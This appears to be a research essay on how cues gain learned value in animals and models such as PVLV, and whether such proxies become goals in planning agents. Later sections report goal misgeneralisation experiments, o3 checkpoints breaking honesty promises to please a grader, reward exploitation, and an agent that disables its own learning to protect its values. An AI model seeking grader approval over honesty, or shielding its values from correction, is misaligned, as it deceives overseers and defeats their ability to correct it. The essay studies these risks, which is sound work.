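| In a different chamber | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| After three more light–lever pairings in the extinction chamber | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

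In the second row, the light with its own connection keeps its value because the learning rule changes only the connections of recently active cues, and the light was absent while the lever lost its value. Rizley and Rescorla's rats behaved this way, while the rats that Rescorla trained with simultaneous cues behaved like those in the last column.

The rat in the second row doesn't necessarily value the light for its own sake. It hasn't encountered the light since the lever stopped bringing food. It could still work out that the light leads to the lever and that the lever now leads to nothing, but it can act on the light's stored value without doing so, and that value stays the same if it doesn't.

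The third row is a prediction that would help test the reminder explanation. If the light works only through the lever, it should recover wherever the lever does. A light that had lost a value of its own during extinction might recover there too, so the test would work best if the experimenter also measured how strongly the light brings the lever to mind.

The last row assumes that the light can lose value as easily as it gained it, which may not be true in PVLV. The path from the amygdala to the dopamine cells passes on increases in expected reward but not decreases, and Mollick and colleagues say the system is "strongly biased" towards learning about improvements. Pauses in dopamine firing have to come through the lateral habenula. If a worthless lever follows the light, the rat's expectation drops, but that drop alone doesn't cause a pause that could lower the light's value. Simulation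 2a suggests how the light could still lose value. By the end of extinction, the cue itself causes a small dip in dopamine, and Pan and colleagues (2008) reported such pauses in some real dopamine cells. If the lever caused a dip, the rat could slowly learn that the light is worthless too. Mollick and colleagues did not simulate this chain, so it is unclear how long the light's value would last in the full model.

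### What stops value from spreading

Further experience can turn a second-order cue into its opposite, which is one reason an animal doesn't end up chasing most of what it sees. In the chain above, the light always meant that the lever would come *without* food. Yin, Barnet and Miller (1994) paired a second cue with a trained cue on some trials, without the outcome, while the trained cue kept bringing its outcome on others. The second cue at first gained some of the trained cue's power, but with more pairings it became a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that the expected event won't happen. In an experiment with rats that Gostolupce and colleagues describe, the change came sooner when the two cues appeared together than when one followed the other. Twenty simultaneous pairings favoured inhibition, and after 100 pairings the second cue was an inhibitor in both arrangements.

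Courville, Daw and colleagues explain the change as a reasonable response to limited evidence. With only a few trials, an animal does best to assume a simple world in which things that occur together have the same consequences. More evidence can support a more complicated model in which the added cue cancels the outcome. Mollick and colleagues take a similar view of the early stage. They call the added cue's positive value irrational if the aim is only to predict reward, since the cue perfectly predicts that none will come. But they suggest that this way of learning is a useful shortcut that sometimes goes wrong.

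In simulation 3c, Mollick and colleagues also turned the second cue into an inhibitor, but they did so by keeping it on until food would have been due rather than by adding trials. The cue was then active during the pause in dopamine, so the opposing units learned to associate it with no food, and the cue came to suppress dopamine. They describe the longer cue as a substitute for the animal's memory of it, which the model lacks. The simulation shows that the same learning rule can give a cue positive or negative value, but it doesn't explain why the value would change from one to the other with practice.

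Value also spreads less to a new cue when another cue already predicts the valuable one. *How common is a common error term?* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned that a red key light came before food, and then that a click or a diffuse light came before the red light. The experimenters then added a white key light to the click or diffuse light. These birds were slower to start pecking the white light than birds for which the accompanying cue had no earlier link with the red light. This is blocking one step further from food, where the white light gained less value because the birds could already predict the red light from the click or diffuse light.

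If O'Reilly and colleagues are right that conditioning beyond the second order is weak or absent, that would further limit longer chains. The 2020 learning rule has no such limit, so a third cue could gain value from the light as the light did from the lever. But each step would normally pass on only part of the value, and each unrewarded trial would give the animal another chance to learn that no food was coming.

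Because learning depends on surprise, a cue that has acquired value can keep it. A conditioned inhibitor, for example, doesn't lose its negative value when it appears alone, because the animal wasn't expecting a reward that the inhibitor could cancel, so nothing surprising happens. Similarly, a valued cue can become an inhibitor only if the trained cue it appears with keeps bringing its outcome on other trials. Otherwise the animal has no expectation for the second cue to contradict. A rat that often saw the lever with food, and often saw the light and lever without it, would soon learn that the light was a bad sign. But a rat that saw the light a few times and then rarely saw either of them could go on valuing the light long after the lever had stopped bringing food.

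## When would a learned value become a goal in an agent that plans?

A rat can run to a lever without first imagining the lever. A planning agent compares futures that it could bring about and then works towards one of them, perhaps by a route it has never tried. A cue can become a goal for such an agent only if the value that the agent has learned for the cue affects this comparison. The argument that this would happen has four premises:

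1. Things that predict a primary reward gain learned value.
2. When the agent plans, it judges the futures it imagines by that learned value.
3. The agent holds the future it chooses as a goal and directs its behaviour towards it.
4. Later experience does not remove the value.

If all four are true, the agent will keep pursuing the predictor even after it stops bringing reward. Decades of animal experiments support the first premise. Researchers disagree much more about whether planners judge futures by learned value and whether experience would correct them.

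### Which things gain value?

Animals have learned to value levers, lit keys and poker chips, so the first premise is fairly safe. A brain-like AGI could come to value a much wider range of things, because its learned values would attach to the concepts in its model of the world. To a first approximation, Byrnes says, the brain assigns credit to whatever thought is active when a reward arrives. An agent can't want something it has no concept of, even if it would find it very rewarding.

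The agent's wiring also affects which concept gets credit for an outcome. Rats easily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before illness and to freeze at a sound that came before a shock, but they don't easily learn to link a taste with a shock or a sound with illness. A designer could similarly restrict which concepts can gain value.

The order in which an agent learns concepts also matters. Once one concept predicts the reward well, little prediction error remains to raise the value of other concepts, as in blocking. A robot that learns to recognise the light on its charging dock before it understands batteries might give the light credit that it would otherwise have given to the idea of charging.

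### Human preferences as critic values

Seth Herd, a co-author of the 2020 version of PVLV, has proposed that human preferences come largely from the brain's critic, which evaluates situations and plans. If someone values freedom, Herd's theory implies that their concept of freedom has gained value much as a lever does for a rat, and can trigger dopamine. Useful steps gain value in the same way. A programmer may like the idea of writing a function that solves part of a problem because such steps have led to working programs before. The theory therefore doesn't sharply distinguish a person's deepest values from a handy subgoal. They differ in how much value the critic gives them and in which situations.

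Herd argues that planners need a critic because they can't follow every plan through to food or warmth. A chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position, and programs such as AlphaZero do this with a learned estimate. Herd also cites some evidence that money and social approval produce similar activity in human brain scans, and that monkeys' dopamine cells respond when the animals are about to learn how much water they will get, even though knowing won't change the amount.

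This evidence fits the theory but doesn't establish it. A signal that responds to money need not be the one people use to compare plans. Herd also acknowledges that we have no direct evidence about how the critic works in complex or abstract matters.

One objection is that if thinking about freedom could trigger dopamine, people could satisfy themselves by daydreaming. Herd replies that the critic learns to tell imagination from reality. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining a meal is very hungry by evening, and the critic can learn from that. The same disappointment should lower the value of any cue that isn't followed by reward. So if Herd is right, planners judge futures by learned value, but a learned value that doesn't predict reward may not last long.

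### O'Reilly's Rubicon framework

O'Reilly expects goals to stay closer to the needs of the body. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), he writes that goals are not arbitrary but ultimately come from biological needs, among which he includes social connection. His framework is named after the Rubicon, the river Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. The psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer had used the same idea in 1987 to separate choosing a goal from pursuing it.

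*Rubicon*, a page from the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains how an agent adopts a goal. An agent without a goal looks for cues to outcomes it might obtain, such as food. It thinks of a plan for each outcome and weighs the benefit against effort, risk and uncertainty. If the best option is good enough, the agent commits to it, and the prefrontal cortex keeps the outcome and plan active until the agent succeeds or gives up.

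In this framework, the agent evaluates the reward a cue predicts, not the cue itself. According to *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model*, the documentation for the group's computer model, the basolateral amygdala translates a cue into the reward it predicts, and the orbitofrontal cortex represents that reward as a possible goal. Cells in the basal ganglia then help determine whether the agent adopts the goal. The cells for a particular reward can fire only if they also receive a signal from the matching drive, so a cue for food can't produce a goal in an animal that isn't hungry. This requirement adds the link between need and value that the 2020 version of PVLV lacked.

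The drive signal would help explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats rushed to the salt lever once they craved salt. It fits less well with Balleine's rats, which kept pressing a lever for food when they were full. Rats with a damaged orbitofrontal cortex also still worked for a cue's general value, but no longer as a means to a particular reward. Learned value therefore seems to have some other way to influence behaviour in real brains, even if Rubicon is right about how they select goals such as eating.

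O'Reilly's simulation of a rat, Emery, doesn't settle whether a cue could become a goal. Emery lives in a four-armed maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables, and on each run it lacks two things it needs. It learns to choose a target that suits its needs. But the only rewards in the maze are primary ones, so the simulation can't show what Emery would do with something like a token.

O'Reilly lists two relevant questions as unanswered: how money comes to drive the brain's reward pathways, and how an arbitrary pattern of neural activity can become a new goal. Without those answers, the framework explains why hungry animals adopt food as a goal better than it explains why people adopt goals far removed from any bodily need.

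### A robot and its dock light

Imagine a robot with a battery drive, $d$, which is 1 when the battery is empty and 0 when it is full. A light on its dock comes on just before charging starts. In training, a charge always followed the light, and the robot has learned a value of 0.9 for the light.

The robot can now either drive to the dock or press a nearby switch. Driving to the dock takes 0.2 units of effort and produces the light and then a charge. Pressing the switch takes 0.05 units and produces only the light. The robot knows exactly what each action will do.

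A critic that scores the light and a planner that scores the predicted charge would evaluate an action as follows:

$$\text{light score} = 0.9 \times \text{light} - \text{cost}$$

$$\text{charge score} = d \times \text{charge} - \text{cost}$$

Here "light" and "charge" are 1 if the action produces them and 0 if it doesn't. The robot could also count both, as it would in Rigoli's theory, where a cue's stored value becomes part of the planner's reward function. The table gives the scores for a low battery ($d = 0.8$) and a full one ($d = 0$). Doing nothing scores 0.

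| What the robot scores | Dock, low battery | Switch, low battery | Dock, full battery | Switch, full battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Charge | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Both | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The robot that scores only the light always presses the switch, and eventually its battery runs out. The robot that scores the charge docks when its battery is low and does nothing when it is full, as O'Reilly's framework would predict.

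The robot that scores both is harder to diagnose. It docks whenever $d$ is above 0.15 and plays with the switch the rest of the time. Someone who tested it only with a low battery would think charge was its only goal.

How a real planner uses the critic partly determines which of these it would resemble. Herd's chess player consults the critic only where its search stops. If the robot's search stops as soon as the light comes on, both actions get credit for the light, and the robot picks the easier one. If the robot looks one step further, it compares a charged battery with an uncharged one. It will then dock when its battery is low, as long as its critic gives a low value to being uncharged beside a lit lamp. A critic used this way misleads the planner only when the planner can't search past the cue.

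Looking further ahead doesn't help the robot that scores both, because it already foresees that the switch brings no charge but still counts the light as a benefit along the way. The second premise therefore depends largely on whether the planner uses a learned value as an estimate of consequences it hasn't worked out or as a reward in its own right. The animal experiments don't settle this, and in people the two uses would often lead to the same choice.

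### Holding on to a goal

Some evidence supports the third premise, that an agent holds the future it has chosen as a goal. *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model* cites experiments that recorded from brain cells and controlled them with light. These experiments support the idea that the basal ganglia lock a goal state in place. People also often find it hard to stop something they have started. O'Reilly describes people who binge-watch a television series and then realise with disgust how much time they have wasted. He thinks that giving up on a goal is unpleasant in itself, so people may carry on even when they no longer value the outcome much.

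Holding a goal in this sense is far from having a terminal goal. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes an active goal as lasting seconds to minutes and compares it to a single step on a long journey. A robot could hold "reach the light" as a goal for a minute just because the light is on the way to the charger.

According to the same source, rodents work for rewards in bouts separated by pauses, as if they were adopting a goal and then dropping it. Pigeons don't show this pattern in comparable tasks, perhaps because their goal systems are less developed. If so, the many pigeon experiments on conditioned reinforcement may be weak evidence about what a planning agent would hold as a goal.

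A proxy might also become a goal if it is one of the signs of progress that keep an agent going. O'Reilly points out that video games hold people's attention with small rewards and indicators of progress. In Emery's simulated brain, dopamine responds to each step towards the target. A robot built this way could find the dock light rewarding because the light normally shows that the robot is getting closer to a charge.

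O'Reilly raises the related question of whether the brain counts a goal as achieved when the animal first sees the outcome, first tastes it, or has consumed all of it. A robot that counted its goal as achieved at the first sign of success would stop when the light came on.

Commitment can also help an agent correct its values. If an agent fails after a half-hearted attempt, it can't tell whether the plan was bad or it didn't try hard enough, so a failure after real effort is more informative. In Rubicon, giving up causes a drop in dopamine that lowers the agent's estimate of what the goal was worth. A robot that pressed the switch to get a charge would learn from its failure in this way. But if its goal was the light, it would succeed every time, and would learn that the switch was useless only if some other part of the robot still expected a charge.

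### Would a capable agent know better?

An intelligent robot can make this mistake even if it knows that the light is only a light. In the example, the robot that scores the light predicts correctly that the switch brings no charge, but it presses the switch anyway.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two learning processes in a brain-like AGI. One improves the agent's model of the world, and the other uses reward to change what the agent wants. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change your desires, but trying a new activity and enjoying it gives you a new one.

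Fear of spiders shows that the gap can last a long time in people. Someone may know that garden spiders are harmless and still fear them after thousands of encounters. Byrnes suggests this happens because the brain's prediction of alarm can itself cause alarm, which then seems to confirm the prediction. He also describes a gap in the opposite direction. He has never tried cocaine, and although he knows it would give him very intense feelings, imagining it leaves him mostly unmoved.

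Both cases make it hard to argue that accurate knowledge must correct an agent's values, though neither is quite like the dock light. A person with a phobia is usually reacting to a spider, or the thought of one, rather than planning to obtain something.

Knowledge does help an agent that values the right thing. A robot that values charge has no reason to press the switch once it learns that the switch doesn't charge it. Knowledge can also help an agent with several goals. Byrnes thinks that intelligent people tend to resolve contradictions they notice among their preferences, and he expects the same of AGIs. A robot that valued both light and charge might notice that playing with the switch was using up power and decide to break the habit. A robot that valued only the light would have no competing goal and so no reason to stop.

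### Would experience correct the value?

Suppose that each press of the switch without a charge lowers the light's value by 10% for the robot that scores only the light. If the robot learns one value for both the light at the dock and the light from the switch, docking loses value as fast as pressing does, and pressing still takes less effort. The robot presses 28 times before it stops, and by then it has no reason to dock either. But if it learns a separate value for each light, it prefers docking after only two presses. Experience therefore corrects the robot quickly only if its critic can distinguish the light at the dock from the light from the switch.

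Byrnes describes this kind of learning as sculpting the agent's desires, and argues that it can go wrong in two ways. If the sculpting stops too soon, the agent keeps desires that don't match its reward function, such as a desire for the light. If it continues long enough, the desires match the reward function very closely, including its mistakes. An AGI that got reward from human approval might force people to approve of it by kidnapping their families. If a designer rewarded our robot for a rising reading on its battery gauge, long training might remove its interest in the light but teach it to tamper with the gauge.

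Byrnes doubts that we could stop the learning at some point in between by switching it off after a set time, because the agent may learn the wrong desire first. People show annoyance when they catch someone misleading them, so an agent can easily learn to avoid getting caught. The desire to be honest isn't connected as directly to people's reactions. The dock light poses a similar problem. It comes on before the charge, so a robot whose learning stopped early might have learned to value little else.

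Byrnes doesn't expect an ordinary cue to keep its value for long once it stops predicting reward. In the comments on the post, a reader argued that a learning system can attach the expectation of reward to almost anything, so an agent's goals would depend heavily on its history. Byrnes replied that a mouse generally unlearns a cue quickly when it no longer predicts food. On this view, an adult animal's goals depend mainly on its reward function and current environment. He accepts that learned values sometimes get stuck, as in phobias, but considers this the exception.

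Byrnes also relies on studies of identical twins, whose personalities are about equally similar whether they grow up together or in different families in the same country. These studies are only indirect evidence, because personality tests measure broad traits, not whether people lose their attachments to particular things once those things stop being useful.

The animal experiments support Byrnes's view for cues that an animal keeps meeting without reward. They support it less for cues that the animal seldom meets, and an extinguished response often returns in a new place. A second-order cue can also keep its value after the cue that gave it that value has lost its own. In the 2007 version of PVLV, the gate on learning can stop extinction early, so that a cue keeps part of its value.

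In 2026, Byrnes restated the problem as a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If an AGI's values keep changing in response to reward, new technology will eventually create situations in which the reward no longer tracks what the designers intended. If the values stop changing, its understanding of the world will still change, and the values will no longer mean what they once did. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but mostly favours letting the values keep changing, as they do in people.

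He also corrected his earlier post, which had linked human compassion to a pause in learning. He had suggested that the brain learns about other people's feelings when they are present and doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. He now thinks that pausing learning by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion rather than kindness. This makes deliberately preserving learned values less attractive, since doing so is about as likely to preserve a value nobody chose as a good one.

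### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory in 2022, expect an agent to end up with many values rather than one. In their account, reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, and the agent need not come to want reward itself. A baby that enjoys some juice becomes more likely to reach for juice on seeing it. As the child learns to plan, the same influence can favour plans that lead to juice, such as going to the kitchen. Turner and Pope call each learned influence a shard, which is active mainly in situations like those where the agent learned it.

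A robot trained at the dock might therefore acquire separate shards for the light, the charge and the person who plugs it in. The robot that scores both light and charge is a simple case of this. Its behaviour depends on which value is stronger at the moment. This seems realistic for people and many animals.

Shard theory is less helpful in predicting which values an agent will acquire. After the same training, some rats approached the lever and others waited at the food tray, so reward history alone doesn't determine what an agent finds attractive. The theory allows for differences between learners, but it would have to specify those differences to predict whether a particular robot would care about the light.

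It is also unclear whether a value that depends on the situation would survive as a goal in a very capable planner. Another reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubted that such values would matter much in an agent more intelligent than people. Byrnes replied that a runner may want to avoid stubbing a toe because the injury would ruin a marathon, but also simply because it hurts. He saw no reason why an AGI couldn't also dislike an outcome in itself.

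The reader didn't deny this, but thought such a dislike would offer little protection against a clever plan. The reader's example was someone whose quickest way to work goes through a smelly passage. If that person thinks of wearing a mask, their dislike of the smell gives them no reason to reject the plan and no longer affects their route. The reader expected agents with long-term goals to get round their momentary preferences in this way. A robot might likewise enjoy the light whenever it was in view but never plan to see it. The light would become a goal only if imagining it from another room were enough to make the robot favour plans that turned it on.

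### Would an agent protect its values?

An agent that plans far ahead might realise that experience will change what it wants. Byrnes thinks that AGIs would usually try to prevent this. He imagines someone who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress on a disarmament project. This person would refuse a drug that would make them content with the world as it is, because the project would fail without their motivation.

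The same reasoning applies to the robot that values only the light. Suppose it expects 1,000 chances to press the switch. If it keeps learning, it will press 28 times and then lose interest. If it turns its learning off, it will press all 1,000 times. By its present values each press is worth 0.85, so the presses are worth about 24 in the first case and 850 in the second. It should be willing to give up as much as 826 in value to stop itself from learning that the light is useless. If it succeeded, its own action would have made the fourth premise true.

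The calculation assumes that the robot cares about future light, understands how its own values change, and can interfere with that change. A rat at a lever probably meets none of these conditions. People meet them to some extent, and Byrnes gives the example of avoiding cigarettes so as not to become addicted. An AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. It might also edit its own learning rate, or build a successor with the same desires and different learning code.

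Byrnes calls this a very strong default but not inevitable, because an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change. People often welcome how their desires have changed over the decades and think they have become wiser, although he concedes that this may be partly rationalisation. The reader who gave the example of the smelly passage suspects that people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, and that a much more intelligent agent would. The same reader adds that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to design a stable agent without an incentive to protect its goals and found it unexpectedly hard.

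Whether a proxy gets this protection depends on how much it influences the agent's plans. A robot that mostly wanted charge, and found the light a distraction, might choose to get rid of its interest in the light, as people delete games from their phones. If it mostly wanted the light, it would protect that interest from being changed by its designers or by experience. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes is willing to rely on an AGI's foresight to preserve the values that matter to it, but this would be reassuring only if the AGI had acquired good values before it could protect them.

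## Could a designer foresee which predictors become goals?

A designer could be fairly confident that an agent will acquire some proxy goal, because any environment rich enough for learning useful skills contains many things that accompany reward, and learning gives value to several of them. Predicting which proxy will form is much harder. The charging robot might come to value the light on its dock, the corner where the dock stands or the person who plugs it in, since all three could predict a charge equally well during training.

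### What gives a cue its pull

How rats respond to a cue depends heavily on its physical form. Roughley and Killcross's rats approached a lever but not a train of clicks. Singer, Bryan and colleagues (2016), in *The sensory features of a food cue influence its ability to act*, covered the lever so that sign-trackers could hear it move but not see it. The rats still approached the lever's location, but they also started going to the food cup, and the sound alone was a much weaker conditioned reinforcer than the visible lever. The sound still predicted food, so prediction wasn't enough to make it attractive. If rats prefer visible levers to sounds because of feeding reflexes, the preference may not carry over to a machine.

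Timing matters too. Mollick and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine in the striatum strengthens a connection if the connection was active roughly 50 milliseconds to two seconds earlier, so a cue that ends well before the reward is probably less likely to become a goal. They also cite recordings by Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in which the dopamine burst at a cue came to reflect the expected value of the reward. A cue that precedes food half the time should therefore cause a smaller burst than one that always precedes it.

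Behaviour doesn't follow this pattern. Heck and colleagues review experiments in which animals approached an unreliable cue more, and more persistently, than a reliable one. Sign-trackers also released more dopamine when the reward was uncertain, which is hard to reconcile with the recordings. Rats that started with very uncertain rewards kept responding more vigorously, whatever their recent rewards had been.

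When animals can choose, though, they almost always take a certain reward over an uncertain one. Heck and colleagues therefore suggest that uncertainty acts more like a challenge than a treat, and that the extra activity may come partly from stress systems that mobilise effort. It could also be a search for better information. Either way, a designer using the Rescorla-Wagner rule would expect an unreliable cue to attract the agent less, which would be wrong for many animals.

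Cues also compete with each other, and blocking gives an advantage to whichever good predictor the agent learns first. Blocking is often only partial in animals, and we should expect the same in PVLV, where an added cue can gain value as long as the food still triggers some dopamine. In the simplified five-trial example of PVLV, the original cue has a value of 0.85 at the start of the fifth trial, and the food still causes a burst of 0.41. A tone added on that trial would gain

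$$0.5 \times 0.41 \times (1 - 0.85) \approx 0.03$$

whereas a tone trained by itself would gain 0.5 on its first trial. The more training the first cue has had, the less is left for the second.

A designer could use these results to guess roughly which predictors would become goals. An agent like a rat should favour a visible object that it can handle, that appears just before the reward and that it learned about early. But the experiments don't show how to weigh these factors when they conflict, and rats with identical training still differ in whether they go to the lever or the food.

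### An agent that ran past the coin

With simple artificial agents, researchers can control the whole training history. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

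The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have. But the right-hand end had predicted reward as well as the coin did, and was apparently easier to learn.

In another environment, a maze with keys and chests, opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

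The keys resemble the lever in sign-tracking experiments more than the end of the CoinRun level does, because they are objects that regularly came before reward. The agent also delayed its reward to get them. But it had no chance to learn that spare keys are useless, so the test is like a rat's first trial after the rules change. A fixed tendency to pick up any key in sight would explain the behaviour just as well as a desire for keys.

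Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler to recognise than the intended goal, or that come up more often. Keys, for example, came up more often than successful chest openings. The rule of thumb is reasonable, but which proxies are simpler depends on the particular network, and a designer may not know this before training it.

### How much variation is enough?

If a proxy forms because it always accompanies the reward, separating the two during training should help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was. However, in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the agent had to find cheese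 near the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the goal. In three maze tasks, a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner, looked for cheese that was usually on a dish, or collected keys for chests. With ordinary training, about 1% of levels had to separate the cheese from the dish before the mouse reliably went for the cheese. The figure was about 10% for the corner and the keys, so the share needed differed tenfold even among simple mazes.

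They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1 and that 1% of levels separate the proxy from the goal. An agent that always pursues the proxy, and plays the other levels optimally, scores on average at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the agent's average is within 0.02 of the best possible, the agent can still be pursuing the proxy when training ends.

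Their remedy is to train the agent on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A second program finds these levels and gives the agent more of them. If the mouse runs to an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere, its regret is high, so it gets more levels of that kind. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the cheese from the corner.

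The best version used the actual highest possible score for each level, and it was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the proxy from the goal. Normally, the program has to estimate this score from its best result so far. In the maze with keys and chests, this estimate was so misleading that one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a reliable reward in the unusual levels, where a designer's reward function is most likely to be wrong.

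### Predicting preferences from training

These experiments show how to discourage a proxy that the designer has already thought of. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which objects an agent would pursue from its training history alone. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession, and some mazes also contained a distractor. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, giving it a choice between the two in 100 mazes per pair.

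The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which option it preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Their model gives each feature, such as red or cross-shaped, a value, and adds these up to get the value of an object. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level. If we leave out the network's tendency to confuse features, each feature of the goal changes by

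$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\,(v^{*} - V)$$

where $V$ is the goal's value before training, $v^{*}$ is the level that training reaches, and $s_i$ is the salience of feature $i$, or how readily the network learns about it. The sum covers the goal's own features, and all other features keep their values. Brown and Young point out the resemblance to the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

Suppose that all features are equally salient and start at 0, and that $v^{*}$ is 1.

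| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the cross gains only half as much value as it would have without the earlier training, because red already accounts for part of the goal's value. This effect is called partial blocking. The diamond keeps all its value, although the agent no longer gets any reward for reaching diamonds. The real agents showed both effects. They still valued features of their first goal after training on the second, and a feature shared by the two goals hindered learning about the new feature.

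A designer would have to estimate salience from data. In Brown and Young's fit, shape accounts for about two thirds of the value of a red cross, but colour accounts for slightly more than half the value of a red diamond. Black had the least influence of all the features, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

With near-ties again excluded, the model predicted the agent's favourite 87.7% of the time. A version given only the last stage of training was right 77.3% of the time, so the earlier history matters. Order mattered much less overall, since a version without the order of the stages was still right 87.1% of the time. The researchers had fitted the model to the same data, but its error was almost as low on agents they had left out of the fitting.

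This is good evidence that a designer can foresee a proxy in a small world after studying many similar agents. But the salience of a feature doesn't seem to carry over from one environment to another. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more there. The results differed even though both groups used mazes, image-processing networks and the same training algorithm. A designer who used the salience values from one experiment to predict the other's result would have been wrong.

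### The grader as a proxy

An agent that understands how it is being trained could also adopt the approval of whatever gives the reward as a proxy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. In the documents for one copy, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

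| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version responded far more strongly to its estimate of the grader's preference. In a separate experiment, an ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

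More varied training may not fix this. Moving the coin works because the agent then gets no reward for running to the end of the level. A model that correctly works out what the grader wants gets its reward however the designers vary the tasks, so the variation doesn't weaken its strategy. A designer could perhaps foresee this proxy, because the grader's approval accompanies reward in every task. But Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else.

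A model may show internal warning signs before it regularly exploits its reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models with a reward that only approximated the intended one. They found that models became able to judge what the evaluator would accept, and where this differed from a correct answer, before they began to exploit the difference regularly. A measure of this ability predicted when the exploitation would start and how severe it would become. This helps a designer who is already training a model, but helps less in choosing the training beforehand.

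### What did the researchers measure?

Few of these experiments measured a learned value directly. Abdel Sadek's group and Brown and Young inferred what their agents valued from where the agents went, and Højmark and colleagues inferred it from how beliefs changed behaviour. The game and maze agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a critic helps to train a separate actor, which chooses what to do.

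Langosco and colleagues tested the critic in CoinRun on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without the coin. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so someone who read the critic's values correctly would still have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

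A more varied world can produce a much better critic. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player collects resources, makes tools and has to eat and drink. They changed one thing at a time in a scene and recorded the value the critic gave. A diamond can be mined only with an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the scenes the critic gave a higher value to having both the diamond and the pickaxe than to having only one or neither.

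The critic's estimate also depended on the agent's needs. In 82% of scenes, nearby water raised the estimate most when the agent was low on both health and water. The figure for food was 83%. Giving the agent the tools and materials of a later stage usually lowered the estimate, even though they were useful, because each achievement earned a reward only once and a full inventory meant that most of the rewards were gone.

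PVLV separates primary from learned value and, in its 2020 version, one kind of reward from another, whereas these agents' PPO critic produces a single number for the whole scene. PVLV also has no actor that explores a maze. A PPO agent can act without using its critic, while in Herd's account of human preferences a planner uses the critic to compare options. The experiments show that reward learning can produce proxies, but because of these differences they can't show which proxies a planner built around PVLV would adopt.

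### Proxy failure in brains and institutions

John and colleagues (2023) include such cases in a general account of proxy failure that covers both institutions and brains. A school that wants its pupils to learn may reward test scores, which gives teachers a reason to raise scores in ways that teach nothing. For the brain, John and colleagues treat the organism's fitness or wellbeing as the goal, and addiction as a case where the reward signal leads behaviour away from that goal.

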